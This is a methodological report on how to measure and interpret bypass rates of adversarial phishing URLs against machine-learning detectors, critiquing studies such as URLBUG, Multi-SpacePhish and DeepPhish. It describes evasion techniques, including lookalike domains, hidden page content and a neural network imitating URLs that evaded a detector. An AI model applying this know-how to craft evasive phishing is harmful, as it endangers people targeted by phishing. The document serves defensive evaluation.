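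**Legal syntax.** URLBUG keeps only URLs that pass a software check against RFC 3986, the standard for URL syntax. Sabir and colleagues showed how much such checks can remove. They tested general-purpose attacks that alter a text's characters or words until a classifier's verdict changes. One of these, DeepWordBug, succeeded against a version of URLNet on 27.10% of 1,080 seeds, or about 293. About 173 of the results were legal URLs, and only 4 also had a deceptive host name, so the success rate after both checks was 0.37%. These figures are not bypass rates, because the attack seems to have changed verdicts on legitimate URLs from "harmless" to "malicious", but they show that an attack program without such checks can produce mostly useless text.

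A check can also be too strict. URLBUG discarded `2netflix.com` on the grounds that a domain name cannot begin with a digit, but `3m.com` is a working address. Mistakes like this remove a class of usable URLs from the test.

An attacker can use an adversarial URL only if they can obtain its domain. Sabir and colleagues checked with the registrar GoDaddy which domains were for sale. About 87% of the host names were available, at a median price of $11.99 a year, but 347 of the 848 names generated for Netflix were not. The check has to cover the registrable domain. To use `store.steampowered.ai-assisted.com`, for example, an attacker needs to control `ai-assisted.com`.

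An available domain may not be useful to an attacker. `hubpages.today` was for sale, but Google Safe Browsing had already listed it as a phishing site. Requiring domains to be available also leaves out the hacked sites and hosted subdomains that some attackers use instead.

**Continued deception.** In the earlier version, a variant without the target's name had to differ from its seed by less than 10% of the whole URL's length, so a long path allowed more edits. A 60-character URL allows at least five, enough to replace every letter of `chase`. The later version describes a stricter limit of one edit. Sabir and colleagues did not test either rule on people, so we do not know how many accepted URLs would fool them.

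Real phishing URLs do not always imitate a brand. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) describes a verified phishing page whose address was a random-looking subdomain of the website builder Weebly. URLBUG's rules would exclude this address unless its seed were almost identical. Requiring visible deception in the URL suits a test of lookalike URLs, but excludes attacks that rely on the message or the page to deceive the victim.

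Each variant must be able to carry the attack. URLBUG's variants usually can once someone registers them, because an attacker who buys a lookalike domain can put any page on it. Variants of phishing seeds may not, because changing one letter of the domain sends visitors to a different site, and changing the path may lead to an error page. Writing a character of the path in its encoded form usually leaves the destination unchanged. The tester can check this by placing a harmless page on a private server and confirming that each variant still reaches it.

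### Are unregistered lookalikes malicious?

About 13% of URLBUG's host names were already registered, and 63.94% of these met at least one of the study's criteria for deception. The abstract of the later version describes this 63.94% as being in malicious use, but the detailed results do not support that description because some of the criteria do not involve an attacker. Companies register lookalikes of their own names to keep them from phishers, and other names redirect visitors to the genuine site or to a page offering the domain for sale.

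The published figures account for most of the 63.94%. About 22 percentage points are names that were on a blocklist or had a registration status that Sabir and colleagues took as a sign of a legal dispute. Some of those status codes also appear when an owner locks a valuable domain against theft, so the 22 points may include harmless names. Defensive registrations make up about 17 points and redirects about 20, though some of the redirects led to blocklisted pages. If we count only the 22 points, about 3% of all the host names that URLBUG generated show evidence of malice.

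None of these registered names were among the later version's 30,000 test URLs. The test URLs were unregistered, so they had no pages or victims. The testers counted them as malicious because they predicted that their buyer would be a phisher.

That prediction is reasonable for many names. For example, someone registered `go-chase.com` on 14 March 2020, after URLBUG had generated it, and it was on seven blocklists by 28 March. The prediction is doubtful for others, such as `target-archery.com`, which contains a retailer's name but would suit an archery club just as well.

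A missing page matters less for a detector that uses only the URL's text, since registration does not change the text. Testing such a detector on URLs without pages can fairly show how often it passes imitations of known brands, but not how often it misses real phishing. These URLs are unsuitable for testing blocklists. In the earlier version, Sabir and colleagues checked 20,000 generated host names with two online services. Google Safe Browsing flagged two and VirusTotal flagged one, and they concluded that the services could not detect the attack. But most of these names had never hosted anything the services could have found, so the failure to flag them does not count as a bypass.

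### Why the two URLBUG results do not combine

The two versions of the study share their seeds and most of their methods, but they report different measures for different sets of detectors.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 41, all using only the URL's text | 50, some also using external features |
| Classifier settings | Mostly defaults | Tuned for the traditional classifiers |
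| Main measure | Average share of adversarial URLs missed | Median Matthews correlation |
| Main result | 66% for famous targets, 85% for less popular ones | From 0.92 on ordinary URLs to 0.02 on adversarial ones |

Even detectors with the same design had very different results in the two versions. A random forest using short character sequences missed 73.09% of adversarial URLs in the earlier version and 42.44% in the later one. For a random forest using simple counts and ratios, the rate rose from 60.32% to 85.36%. Both tests used 30,000 URLs made from the same seeds. The new settings are a likely cause of the differences, and the selection of test URLs may also have differed. A bypass rate therefore describes a particular trained detector, not random forests in general.

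The fall in Matthews correlation from 0.92 to 0.02 overstates the damage for some detectors. The ordinary data had equal numbers of phishing and legitimate URLs, but about 99% of the adversarial test was malicious, and that imbalance alone lowers the score. One classifier, which compares each URL with its nearest neighbours in the training data, missed 10.99% of the adversarial URLs and flagged 2.47% of the legitimate seeds. Its correlation was only 0.24. The same error rates on a balanced set would give about 0.87, slightly above its 0.84 on ordinary URLs. (It used external features, so the missing registration records may have helped it.)

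Most of the detectors, however, failed badly. The one with the best accuracy on ordinary URLs flagged 60.58% of the imitations and 46.64% of the genuine pages, so it could barely tell them apart. On a balanced set, these rates would give a correlation of about 0.14, compared with 0.97 on ordinary URLs.

Both versions also tested adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial URLs, labelled as phishing, to the training data. In the earlier version, Sabir and colleagues retrained 36 detectors on variants of famous brands and tested them on variants of less popular ones. The attacks' average success rate fell by 5.71 percentage points, to about 80%. It fell for 31 detectors and rose for five, in one case by 14.88 points. The training therefore helped little against variants of other brands. It may help more with the brands included in the training data, but this test did not measure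 that.

In the later version, adversarial training reduced how often the traditional classifiers missed malicious URLs but generally increased false alarms. Sabir and colleagues also combined several detectors. The combined detector had a perfect score in cross-validation, where each part of the training data is used in turn for testing, but it missed 32% of variants of popular targets and 92% of variants of less popular ones.

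### Changing the real URL or only the detector's features

To alter a classifier's input, the tester can change the URL itself and let the software recalculate the features, or edit the feature values directly. Direct editing is quicker, and it is the only option when a dataset contains features but not the original URLs. But the edited values may not match any real URL. For instance, a program could set the length to zero while leaving the number of digits at 12.

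Yuan and colleagues describe three places where an attacker could make changes. The first is the website, including its URL, which every phisher controls. The second is the stage that calculates the features, where the edited values must still pass consistency checks. The third is the input to the classifier after those checks, where any value is possible. They argue that tests that edit features can be realistic because an attacker might have broken into the device that runs the detector. But an attacker with that much access might also be able to overwrite the detector's verdict. A bypass rate from edited features applies to such an intruder, not to an ordinary phisher who only sends links.

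*Multi-SpacePhish* extends the experiments in *SpacePhish*, a conference paper. The researchers built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three types of classifier and three feature sets. The feature sets were 35 URL features, 22 page features, and both groups together. The researchers trained each detector 50 times on different random selections of data. As seeds, they used 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught, and they applied 12 attacks to each page.

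One comparison shows how misleading edited features can be. To shorten the URL, the attack replaced it with an address in the style of a link-shortening service. The researchers also predicted how this change would affect the features and entered those values directly. A random forest using only URL features, trained on a dataset called Zenodo, had these results:

| Change | Phishing pages detected | Phishing pages missed |
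|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 4% |
| Real URL replaced with a short link | 100% | 0% |
| Features set to the predicted values | 54% | 46% |
| Many URL features set to "harmless" values | 4% | 96% |

The predicted values gave a bypass rate of 46%, but with the real change the detector caught every page. Anyone relying on the edited features would have wrongly concluded that short links were a serious weakness. Each short link had a random code after the service's address, so it might not have led anywhere. This was enough to test how the detector reacts to the form of a short link, but an attacker would need a working one.

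The attacks that Yuan and colleagues consider most likely require no access to the detector. The strongest of these combined the short link with a change to the page's links that was invisible or hard to notice. It had the following effect on the detection rates of detectors that used all 57 features:

| Classifier | δPhish dataset, before and after | Zenodo dataset, before and after |
|---|---|---|
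| Logistic regression | 86%, 36% | 98%, 32% |
| Random forest | 95%, 77% | 97%, 94% |
| Neural network | 95%, 84% | 97%, 94% |

The abstract gives the loss from realistic attacks as 3–10%. The logistic regressions lost more than that, 50 and 66 percentage points, as did the random forest on δPhish, which lost 18. The paper reports drops close to the abstract's range, 10% and 3%, for random forests that used only page features when the attack changed only the page.

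The abstract also describes some detectors as immune, citing a p-value of 0.22. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the attack had no effect on average. The 0.22 comes from one detector, the random forest on Zenodo. The neural network on the same data had the same average loss of 3 percentage points, but its p-value was 0.002. The main difference was that the random forest's results varied more between the 50 training runs, with a standard deviation under attack of 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for the neural network.

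From those figures, the 95% confidence interval for the random forest's average loss runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. This is consistent with no loss at all, but also with a larger loss than the neural network's. The interval doesn't account for variation between attacks, only variation in training, because all 50 runs used the same 100 phishing pages.

*Multi-SpacePhish* adds attacks that combine changes in different places, and its abstract reports that one of them reduced the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. The detector was a random forest on δPhish that used only page features, and the attack combined an edit at the feature-calculation stage with a large block of page content hidden from visitors. The hidden content alone also reduced the rate from 0.95 to 0, so adding the edit had no measurable effect. An ordinary phisher could hide content this way.

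This result is far worse than the 3–10% loss, but it comes from a broader search. Yuan and colleagues tried 24 new changes to the real page, and many did little or even raised detection. A phisher who cannot see the detector's output would not know which change to choose. The hidden content had no real effect on detectors that used only URL features. On δPhish, the URL-only random forest caught 56% of the pages with or without it. The fall to zero is therefore a serious weakness of some page-based detectors and does not apply to a detector of URL text.

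The researchers also tried hidden links on eight detectors from a security competition. Each detector scored pages by how likely they were to be phishing. For the two most affected detectors, the score fell by 17.5% on average over ten pages. That fall is useful for diagnosis, but a page bypasses a detector only if its score falls below the threshold. Only three of the 20 scores fell below 0.5, to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.49, so the bypass rate would be 15% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.4.

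### Two recent static tests

*URL2Graph++* builds its adversarial URLs by inserting characters into legitimate domains. This can measure how often a detector lets through a slightly misspelled version of a known name. Such variants are hard to detect, since the median detector in URLBUG's tests missed more than 90% of them. But a test that uses only character insertion doesn't measure how well a detector handles added words, hacked sites or hosted subdomains. The test also needs to include the genuine domains to reveal false alarms.

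*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (June 2026) altered a mixture of 5,000 legitimate and phishing URLs and gives these results:

| Change | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|
| Similar-looking characters in the domain | 98.7% |
| Random text added to the domain | 99.1% |
| Encoded characters in the path or query | 99.3% |
| Extra subdomains | 98.9% |
| Extra query parameters | 99.0% |

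These five figures seem to be accuracies rather than detection rates, because the paper subtracts the lowest, 98.7%, from the detector's overall accuracy of 99.24% and reports a drop of 0.54 points. If they are accuracies, 98.7% means 65 errors among 5,000 URLs. With about 2,500 phishing URLs in the sample, the bypass rate would be 2.6% if all the errors were misses and zero if they were all false alarms. If 98.7% is a detection rate, it should be compared with the original detection rate of 99.95%. The share of phishing URLs missed would then have risen 26-fold, from 0.05% to 1.3%.

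Some of the altered URLs were originally legitimate, and the paper does not state whether they were still labelled legitimate after the change. URLBUG would label a legitimate domain with an altered letter as malicious. Flagging such a URL is correct under that rule but a false alarm if the URL keeps its original label.

The kinds of change also made the test easy. The detector uses 16 features, mostly lengths, counts and ratios, and none of them compares the domain's spelling with a known brand's. Replacing the letter l with the digit 1 removes one letter and adds one digit, so the score barely changes, and the detector will usually still catch a phishing URL that it caught before. For the same reason, it has little basis for telling `paypa1.com` from `paypal.com`. When Sabir and colleagues applied similar changes to legitimate seeds, their random forest using counts and ratios missed 85.36%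 of the variants. The choice of seeds may therefore explain much of the gap between that result and the 2026 paper's figures of around 99%.

Two of the other changes, adding subdomains and adding query parameters, probably work against the attacker. They raise counts that the detector uses as features, and the paper says this is their purpose. To evade the detector, an attacker would want to move the features towards values typical of legitimate URLs.

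The figures are still useful as a check on stability. They suggest that small programmatic edits rarely cause this detector to make errors, and a developer could rerun the same 5,000 URLs after each update to see whether that is still true. They do not measure resistance to an attacker who chooses edits to get past the detector.

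## Comparing bypass rates across attacker groups

All the URLs in a static test may come from one program, but a detector in use receives URLs from many attackers. It may block nearly all the URLs from one attacker and a much smaller share from another. To measure these differences, the tester divides the URLs into attacker groups by inferred author, technique or level of capability, and calculates a bypass rate for each group.

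### Assigning URLs to groups

| Grouped by | Question the rate answers | How the tester assigns URLs | How assignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred author | How well does the detector stop this gang? | Looks for shared domains, path patterns or page templates | Two gangs use the same hacked site, or one gang changes its habits |
| Technique | Which disguises does the detector miss? | Records each change when making the URL, or infers it from the text | One URL fits two techniques |
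| Capability | How much do knowledge, queries or money help? | Decides what each simulated attacker may know, query and spend | A URL from a real attack reveals none of this |

Technique is easiest to assign when the tester made the URLs. In the earlier version of their study, Sabir and colleagues tested 10,000 URLs of each of their three types (domain, path and top-level domain), so each type had equal weight. The separate rates showed that a logistic regression using simple counts and ratios missed only 9.06% of the path variants, while the median detector missed about 70%. The same classifier missed 21.80% of ordinary phishing URLs, so it was weak in general but happened to react to this kind of path.

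The types of URL variant overlap. Every path variant also has a new domain, so its bypass rate reflects both changes. `store.steaampowered.com` is listed as an example of a repeated letter, but random letter insertion could produce the same address. A tester who sorts real phishing URLs by technique needs a written rule for such cases, preferably one that two people can apply separately so they can compare their results.

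Authors also use capability labels differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, classifies the DeepPhish attack as grey-box. The attacker needs to know which past URLs got past the detector, and other authors would call an attacker who learns only the detector's verdicts black-box. Two bypass rates for "grey-box attackers" may therefore refer to attackers with different abilities, so it is safer to list the abilities.

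Testers also can't infer an attacker's capability from whether a URL passed the detector. If they call the URLs that pass "skilled" and the rest "crude", the skilled group will have a bypass rate of 100% by definition.

Random mistakes in assigning URLs to attacker groups usually make the groups' bypass rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 40% of URLs from skilled attackers and 1% of those from crude attackers. If a fifth of the URLs labelled skilled are really crude, the measured rate for the skilled group is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 1% = 32.2%. Mistakes that depend on the detector's verdict can create a gap where none exists.

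### How DeepPhish identified two attackers

DeepPhish, an experiment at the security company Cyxtera, compared two inferred attackers and then used a neural network to imitate their URLs. Correa Bahnsen explains in *DeepPhish*, the slides for a December 2018 talk at Black Hat Europe, that the team could learn about the attackers only from their attacks. The team used about 1.1 million confirmed phishing URLs from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing.

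For actor 1, the team started from `naylorantiques.com`, a hacked site with 406 URLs in the collection. They picked out keywords by eye, including `atendimento` and `identificacao` (Portuguese for "customer service" and "identification"), then searched the database and checked the resulting domains by eye. The final group had 1,009 URLs and 106 domains. For actor 2, they started from 13 URLs on `vopus.org` and a single keyword, `tdcanadatrust/index.html`, and ended with 102 URLs and 19 domains.

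SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared* calls the groups the Purple Rain Gang and the Maple Gang and reports that the team could follow both over 18 months. But the evidence that each group was a single gang is weak. The only keyword for actor 2 is a bank's name followed by the most common file name on the web. Any phisher who imitated TD Canada Trust or used the same ready-made phishing kit could have created that folder.

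Some of actor 1's keywords are even less specific, such as `mail`, `TV`, `views` and `ponents`, which looks like a piece of `components`. One of the example URLs contains `components/com_contact/views`, a standard folder in the website software Joomla. A search for these words could match Joomla sites hacked by anyone. The visual checks may have removed such matches, but the slides don't include the criteria used.

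Shared domains are also uncertain evidence of a common attacker, since several attackers may exploit the same site if it has a known weakness. Following links from domain to keyword and on to more domains can then merge unrelated gangs. An attacker who uses a new site and a new template each time would instead appear as many small groups, or as none.

We can test how much a group's rate depends on such decisions by recalculating it under a stricter rule. For actor 1, we could leave out `naylorantiques.com`, which accounts for 40% of the group's URLs. If the rate changed a lot, the original rate would reflect that one hacked site more than the group as a whole.

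### What DeepPhish measured

Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing detection enhanced through machine learning techniques*, a patent on the method, define three quantities that an attacker might want to maximise:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | *E* = *n*<sub>E</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> | Share of the URLs that bypass the detector |
| Success | *S* = *n*<sub>S</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> | Share of the URLs that steal someone's credentials |
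| Operational efficiency | *e* = *n*<sub>T</sub>/*T* | URLs produced per unit of time |

Here *n*<sub>T</sub> is the total number of URLs, *n*<sub>E</sub> the number that bypass the detector, *n*<sub>S</sub> the number that steal credentials and *T* the time spent making all the URLs. *E* is a raw bypass rate. Multiplying *E* by *e* gives the number of URLs that bypass the detector per hour, so an attacker can make up for a low bypass rate by working faster. For example, an attacker who makes 1,000 URLs an hour at *E* = 1% gets 10 past the detector, while one who carefully makes 20 an hour at *E* = 30% gets 6 past it.

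The experiment measured only *E*. The detector was a neural network that reads a URL character by character. The team ran the phishing collection through it, trained a second network to imitate URLs that had passed, and ran the imitations through the detector:

| URLs | Number | Original *E* | Passing URLs implied | *E* of the imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,146,441 | 0.24% | about 2,750 | Not applicable |
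| Actor 1 | 1,009 | 0.69% | 7 | 20.90% |
| Actor 2 | 102 | 4.91% | 5 | 36.28% |

The abstract of another talk, AI Village's *DeepPhish*, lists the same four rates for the two actors. SecurityWeek gives actor 2's original rate as "almost 4%" in one place and 4.9% in another, and the first figure appears to be a mistake.

In the patent, a program imitates the passing URLs by first joining them into one long text and cutting it into overlapping sequences of characters. The network learns to predict the character that follows each sequence. To generate new text, the program gives the network a starting sequence, adds the predicted character, and repeats. A setting that makes the predictions less regular adds variety. The program then splits the text wherever a new `http` begins, removes repeats and forbidden characters, keeps the paths, and attaches each one to a domain that the actor had already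 hacked.

One training URL on the slides ends in `/atendimento/menu-opcoes-fone-facil/3`. A generated path begins `/arendipemto/nenu-opcines-fone-facil`, which resembles the original but is no longer correct Portuguese. The attacker could still use it, because someone who controls a hacked site can put a page at any path.

### How far to trust the increase

The rise from 0.69% to 20.90% doesn't measure the neural network's effect, because the two rates have different starting points. The first covers all of actor 1's known URLs, while the network imitated only the few that the detector had missed. Those seed URLs had a bypass rate of 100%, so the network's output did worse than its seeds, and the detector caught about four in five of the imitations.

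An attacker can't keep sending the same seven URLs, since blocklists will include them, so new URLs that pass 20.90% of the time may be valuable. But an attacker might do as well without a neural network. A simple control would be to change a few letters at random in the paths of the passing URLs, attach the altered paths to the same domains, and test the results. DeepPhish had no such control, so we can't tell how much the network contributed and how much came from starting with URLs that already worked.

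This comparison matters more because the networks may have had very little training text. If each network learned only from its actor's passing URLs, the one for actor 1 had about seven URLs, or perhaps 500 characters, and the one for actor 2 had about five URLs. A network trained on so little text will mostly reproduce its examples with variations, so even a large set of generated URLs may contain only a few distinct patterns.

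Correa Bahnsen's slides do not include the number of generated URLs, so a rate of 20.90% could mean 14 of 67 URLs or 20,900 of 100,000. A large number would not by itself make the rate reliable, because the generated URLs could be near-copies that evade or fail to evade the detector together.

#### The original rates may be too low

The detector's results suggest that the baseline was unusually favourable to it. In cross-validation, which tested it on URLs left out of its training, it missed 1.07% of phishing URLs. On the full collection it missed 0.24%, less than a quarter of that rate.

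The likely explanation is that the full collection included the detector's training data. Correa Bahnsen's slides describe training data with 1,000,000 phishing URLs from PhishTank, the same source as the 1,146,441 in the later test. Suppose the detector had trained on a million of these and missed 1.07% of the other 146,441, or about 1,570. That would leave about 1,180 misses among the million training URLs, a rate of 0.12%. A detector could plausibly do that much better on URLs it has already seen. However, a different threshold or a later version of the detector could also explain the gap. *PhreshPhish* lists leakage, in which test data overlap with training data, among the faults that make published phishing results too optimistic.

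The imitations were new, so the detector had no such advantage with them. As a rough illustration, if training had lowered both actors' original bypass rates by the same factor as the overall rate, about 4.5, the corrected rates would be 3.1% for actor 1 and 21.9% for actor 2. The increase would then be about sevenfold instead of 30-fold for actor 1, and about 1.7-fold instead of sevenfold for actor 2. The true correction could be smaller or larger for either actor.

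Training data may also explain part of the gap between the actors. Actor 1 had ten times as many URLs in the collection, which would have given the detector more chances to learn that actor's habits. The actors also used different languages and hosting. Actor 2's higher rate is therefore weak evidence of greater skill. The original rates are also based on only about seven and five passing URLs, too few to estimate either rate precisely.

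Selection could push the original rates the other way. The patent's method keeps only actors whose *E* exceeds a chosen threshold, which favours groups that did well partly by luck. Sabir and colleagues say that DeepPhish identified three actors and used the most effective clusters, but the slides cover only two actors. If the team dropped the third because its rate was low, the remaining rates are less representative of phishing gangs.

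It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a bypass. The patent counts URLs that get past a "proactive" detector, such as a classifier. Sheridan's (2018) news report *DeepPhish*, based on an interview with Correa Bahnsen, describes an effective URL as one that neither a blocklist nor a machine-learning detector blocked. A blocklist of exact URLs would stop many old URLs but almost no newly generated ones, so including it would widen the gap between the two rates. PhishTank contains only reported URLs, so the originals also exclude any that nobody noticed.

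#### Results on other detectors

Sabir and colleagues ran DeepPhish's URLs through 41 detectors that had played no part in choosing the seeds, which makes their results a useful check. The six neural detectors missed 7.55% to 21.55% of the URLs, with an average of 14.20%. The 35 traditional classifiers missed 15.09% to 81.13%. The highest rate came from a support vector machine that also missed 29.39% of ordinary phishing URLs.

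These results support the direction of DeepPhish's finding. The neural detectors labelled 97.71% of ordinary URLs correctly on average, and half of those URLs were phishing, so they missed at most about 4.6% of ordinary phishing URLs. That is a third of their average miss rate for the generated URLs. The generated URLs therefore seem harder to detect than ordinary phishing URLs, even for unrelated detectors.

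But the size of the effect depends heavily on the detector. The two neural detectors that read only characters, which are the most similar to Cyxtera's, missed 7.55% and 8.34%, both well below 20.90%. One reason may be that the seeds were URLs Cyxtera's own detector had missed, so the imitations exploited weaknesses peculiar to that detector. Sabir and colleagues object that the attack depends on the model used to select its seeds.

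### Bypassing the detector and deceiving the victim

In the abstract of the *DeepPhish* talk, Correa Bahnsen (2018) writes that intelligent algorithms could increase attackers' "success" by up to 3,000%. The experiment, in which nobody clicked on the generated URLs, measured what the patent calls effectiveness, *E*, not success, *S*.

According to the patent, raising one of the two sometimes lowers the other. The garbled Portuguese in the generated path shows how this might happen. A misspelling can move a URL away from the patterns a detector has learned, but it can also put off a victim who reads the address.

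If a URL must pass the detector before it can steal anything, then *S* equals *E* multiplied by the share of passing URLs that steal credentials. For actor 1, *E* rose by a factor of 30, so the imitations would leave the attacker worse off only if that share fell below a thirtieth of its original value. For actor 2, the threshold is about a seventh. Such large falls seem unlikely if most victims never look at the path, but DeepPhish has no data on this. If the original bypass rates were underestimated, smaller falls would be enough to leave the attacker worse off.

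### Ratios and absolute rates

The 3,000% in the abstract is a ratio, and ratios rank the two actors differently from absolute rates:

| | Before | After | Ratio | Extra passing URLs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 | 0.69% | 20.90% | 30 | 202 |
| Actor 2 | 4.91% | 36.28% | 7 | 314 |

Actor 1 gained about four times as much as actor 2 by the ratio, but actor 2 gained 50% more than actor 1 in additional URLs that get through. A defender who has to deal with the phishing links that arrive will usually care more about the number of additional URLs.

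Actor 2 also could not have matched actor 1's ratio. Its bypass rate started at 4.91%, so even if every generated URL had passed, the rate would have risen only about 20-fold. Actor 1's starting rate was so low that its ratio is sensitive to small changes in the number of missed URLs. If the detector had missed six or eight of actor 1's original URLs instead of seven, the increase would have been 35-fold or 26-fold, with no change in the imitations' bypass rate.

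A report should give both the absolute rates and the counts behind them. Readers can calculate the ratio from the rates, but they can't recover the rates from the ratio alone. A 30-fold increase could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.3% or from 1% to 30%.

### The defenders' retraining

In the second half of the experiment, Cyxtera's defenders retrained their detector to account for DeepPhish's URLs. SecurityWeek reports that this "successfully reduced" the attack's effectiveness and that the defenders won, but it gives no bypass rate after retraining.

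Without that number, we can't judge how successful the retraining was. A fall from 20.90% to either 19% or 0.5% would count as a reduction, but at 19% the attacker would still get through 27 times as often as with the original URLs. SecurityWeek also quotes Correa as saying that anti-phishing technology with AI "will always come out on top", which goes far beyond what a single round of retraining with no published result can support.

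To support a claim about retraining, the defenders would need to report each actor's bypass rate before and after retraining, measured on generated URLs left out of the training data. Near-copies of the training URLs would make the test too easy, so it would be better to hold out whole families of paths, or to train on actor 1's imitations and test on actor 2's. The defenders would also need to report the false-alarm rate, which retraining can raise. The original detector's cross-validation results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, if each fold had equal numbers of phishing and legitimate URLs.

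The patent also describes a loop in which the defenders retrain, measure each actor's effectiveness again, select the URLs that now bypass the detector, and generate new imitations.

### What a pooled rate hides

A pooled bypass rate combines all groups and weights each by its number of URLs, so a small group can have almost no effect on it. Actor 2 supplied 102 of the 1,146,441 URLs in the collection, or 0.009%. If all 102 had bypassed the detector, the pooled rate would have risen from 0.240% to 0.248%.

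If we replaced both actors' original URLs with the same number of imitations, the detector would miss about 211 of actor 1's URLs instead of 7, and 37 of actor 2's instead of 5. The pooled rate would rise to 0.26%. Anyone who tracked only the pooled rate would probably attribute the increase to chance, even though two attackers had become far better at evading the detector.

The pooled rate correctly describes what would happen to a URL drawn at random from the collection. But a bank that actor 2 is attacking does not receive a random sample of those URLs, so the relevant rate for that bank is 4.91% before the imitations and 36.28% after, subject to the doubts about those numbers.

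#### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Pooled rates can also put two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose one laboratory tests detector A on 900 crude and 100 skilled URLs, and another tests detector B on 500 of each. Both use the same definitions of crude and skilled, and both detectors have the same false-alarm rate. The results are invented:

| | Crude URLs missed | Skilled URLs missed | Pooled bypass rate |
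|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9 of 900 (1%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 49 of 1,000 (4.9%) |
| Detector B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 154 of 1,000 (15.4%) |

B misses a smaller share than A of both the crude URLs and the skilled ones. Its pooled bypass rate is three times A's only because half of its test URLs were skilled, compared with a tenth of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

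The remedy is to reweight both sets of results to the same mix. The tester chooses a weight *w* for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies it by the group's bypass rate *r*:

reweighted rate = *w*<sub>crude</sub> × *r*<sub>crude</sub> + *w*<sub>skilled</sub> × *r*<sub>skilled</sub>

With half the weight on each group, A's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. B's stays at 15.4%, because its test already had that mix. Other mixes give different rates but the same order:

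| Share of skilled URLs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 15.4% |

B will have the lower overall bypass rate under any common mix, because it is better against both groups. The weights affect the ranking only when each detector is better against a different group. Suppose detector C misses 0.2% of crude URLs and 45% of skilled ones. C then has a lower overall bypass rate than A only if skilled URLs make up less than about 14% of the mix, so which of the two is better depends on the mix each buyer faces.

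The weights should match the attacks that whoever uses the rate expects. A public collection such as PhishTank may be a poor source for these weights, because its mix depends on which URLs people report. A careful attacker may appear there less often than a careless one who sends just as many links.

Giving a small group more weight also makes the pooled rate less precise. In A's original test, each additional missed URL from the skilled group would have raised the pooled rate by 0.1 percentage points. After reweighting to equal shares, it would raise the rate by 0.5 points, because the group's 100 URLs now carry half the total weight. Reweighting can't account for a group with no test URLs, however common that group is in practice.

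Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a group. If the second laboratory's skilled URLs were easier to detect than the first's, B's 30% and A's 40% are not comparable. Running both detectors on the same URLs avoids this problem and makes the mix of attacker groups identical, so the reversal can't occur.

### When to report the worst group

Averaging bypass rates over groups assumes that attackers will keep to the mix the tester chose. This is often a poor assumption when the groups are techniques, because a phisher can easily switch from one disguise to another. A phisher who learns that a detector misses 95% of URLs with small character edits and 38% of those with added words will use character edits. The highest rate for any technique is therefore a better guide than the average to what an informed attacker can achieve.

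The worst group also matters when its attacks would do unusual damage, or when nobody knows what share of attacks comes from each group. A company choosing between detectors A and B for its payments staff might compare only the bypass rates for skilled attackers, 40% for A and 30% for B, because one successful attack on those staff could cost more than hundreds of successful attacks on other employees.

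The argument is weaker when attackers are grouped by inferred author, because one gang can't adopt another's methods as easily as it can change a letter in a domain. The kind of imitation that DeepPhish simulated would make adopting them easier. For a service that protects the general public, the bypass rate for a mix of attacks that reflects the expected traffic will usually be more informative than the rate for the most successful gang.

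When a tester compares many small groups, the highest measured bypass rate is likely to be higher than that group's true rate, because the tester picked it for being the highest. Suppose there are 50 groups of 100 independent URLs, and the detector's true bypass rate is 5% for every group. The chance that at least one group has a measured rate of 10% or more is about three in four. Calling that group the most dangerous would be a mistake, since all 50 have the same true rate.

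To guard against this, the tester can define the groups before seeing the detector's verdicts, set a minimum size for each, and retest the group with the highest bypass rate on fresh URLs. If that rate was high by luck, the second measurement will probably be closer to the other groups' rates. A second sample is more useful than any further analysis of the first for small groups such as actor 2, where perhaps five of 102 URLs passed.

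## Estimating the error in a bypass rate

If a tester collected a second set of URLs from the same attacker, the bypass rate would probably differ slightly. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such chance differences could be. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of many repeated tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. For a bypass rate, the corresponding population is all the URLs the attacker might send.

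### An interval for a low rate

The textbook interval for a measured rate *p* among *n* URLs is *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. It relies on a normal approximation that works badly when *p* is close to 0 or *n* is small, and many bypass tests have both problems. The Wilson interval works better:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence

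It contains every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors. The table applies both formulas to DeepPhish's original rates, using the nearest whole numbers of passing URLs, and to an invented test with no bypasses:

| | Passing URLs | Measured rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 | 7 of 1,009 | 0.7% | 0.2% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
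| Actor 2 | 5 of 102 | 4.9% | 0.7% to 9.1% | 2.1% to 11.0% |
| Invented test | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to 95%. The true rates ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so 92.5% is an average, and the normal formula does much worse at low rates. If the true bypass rate is 1% and the tester uses 100 URLs, there is a 37% chance that none will pass, which would give a normal interval of 0% to 0%.

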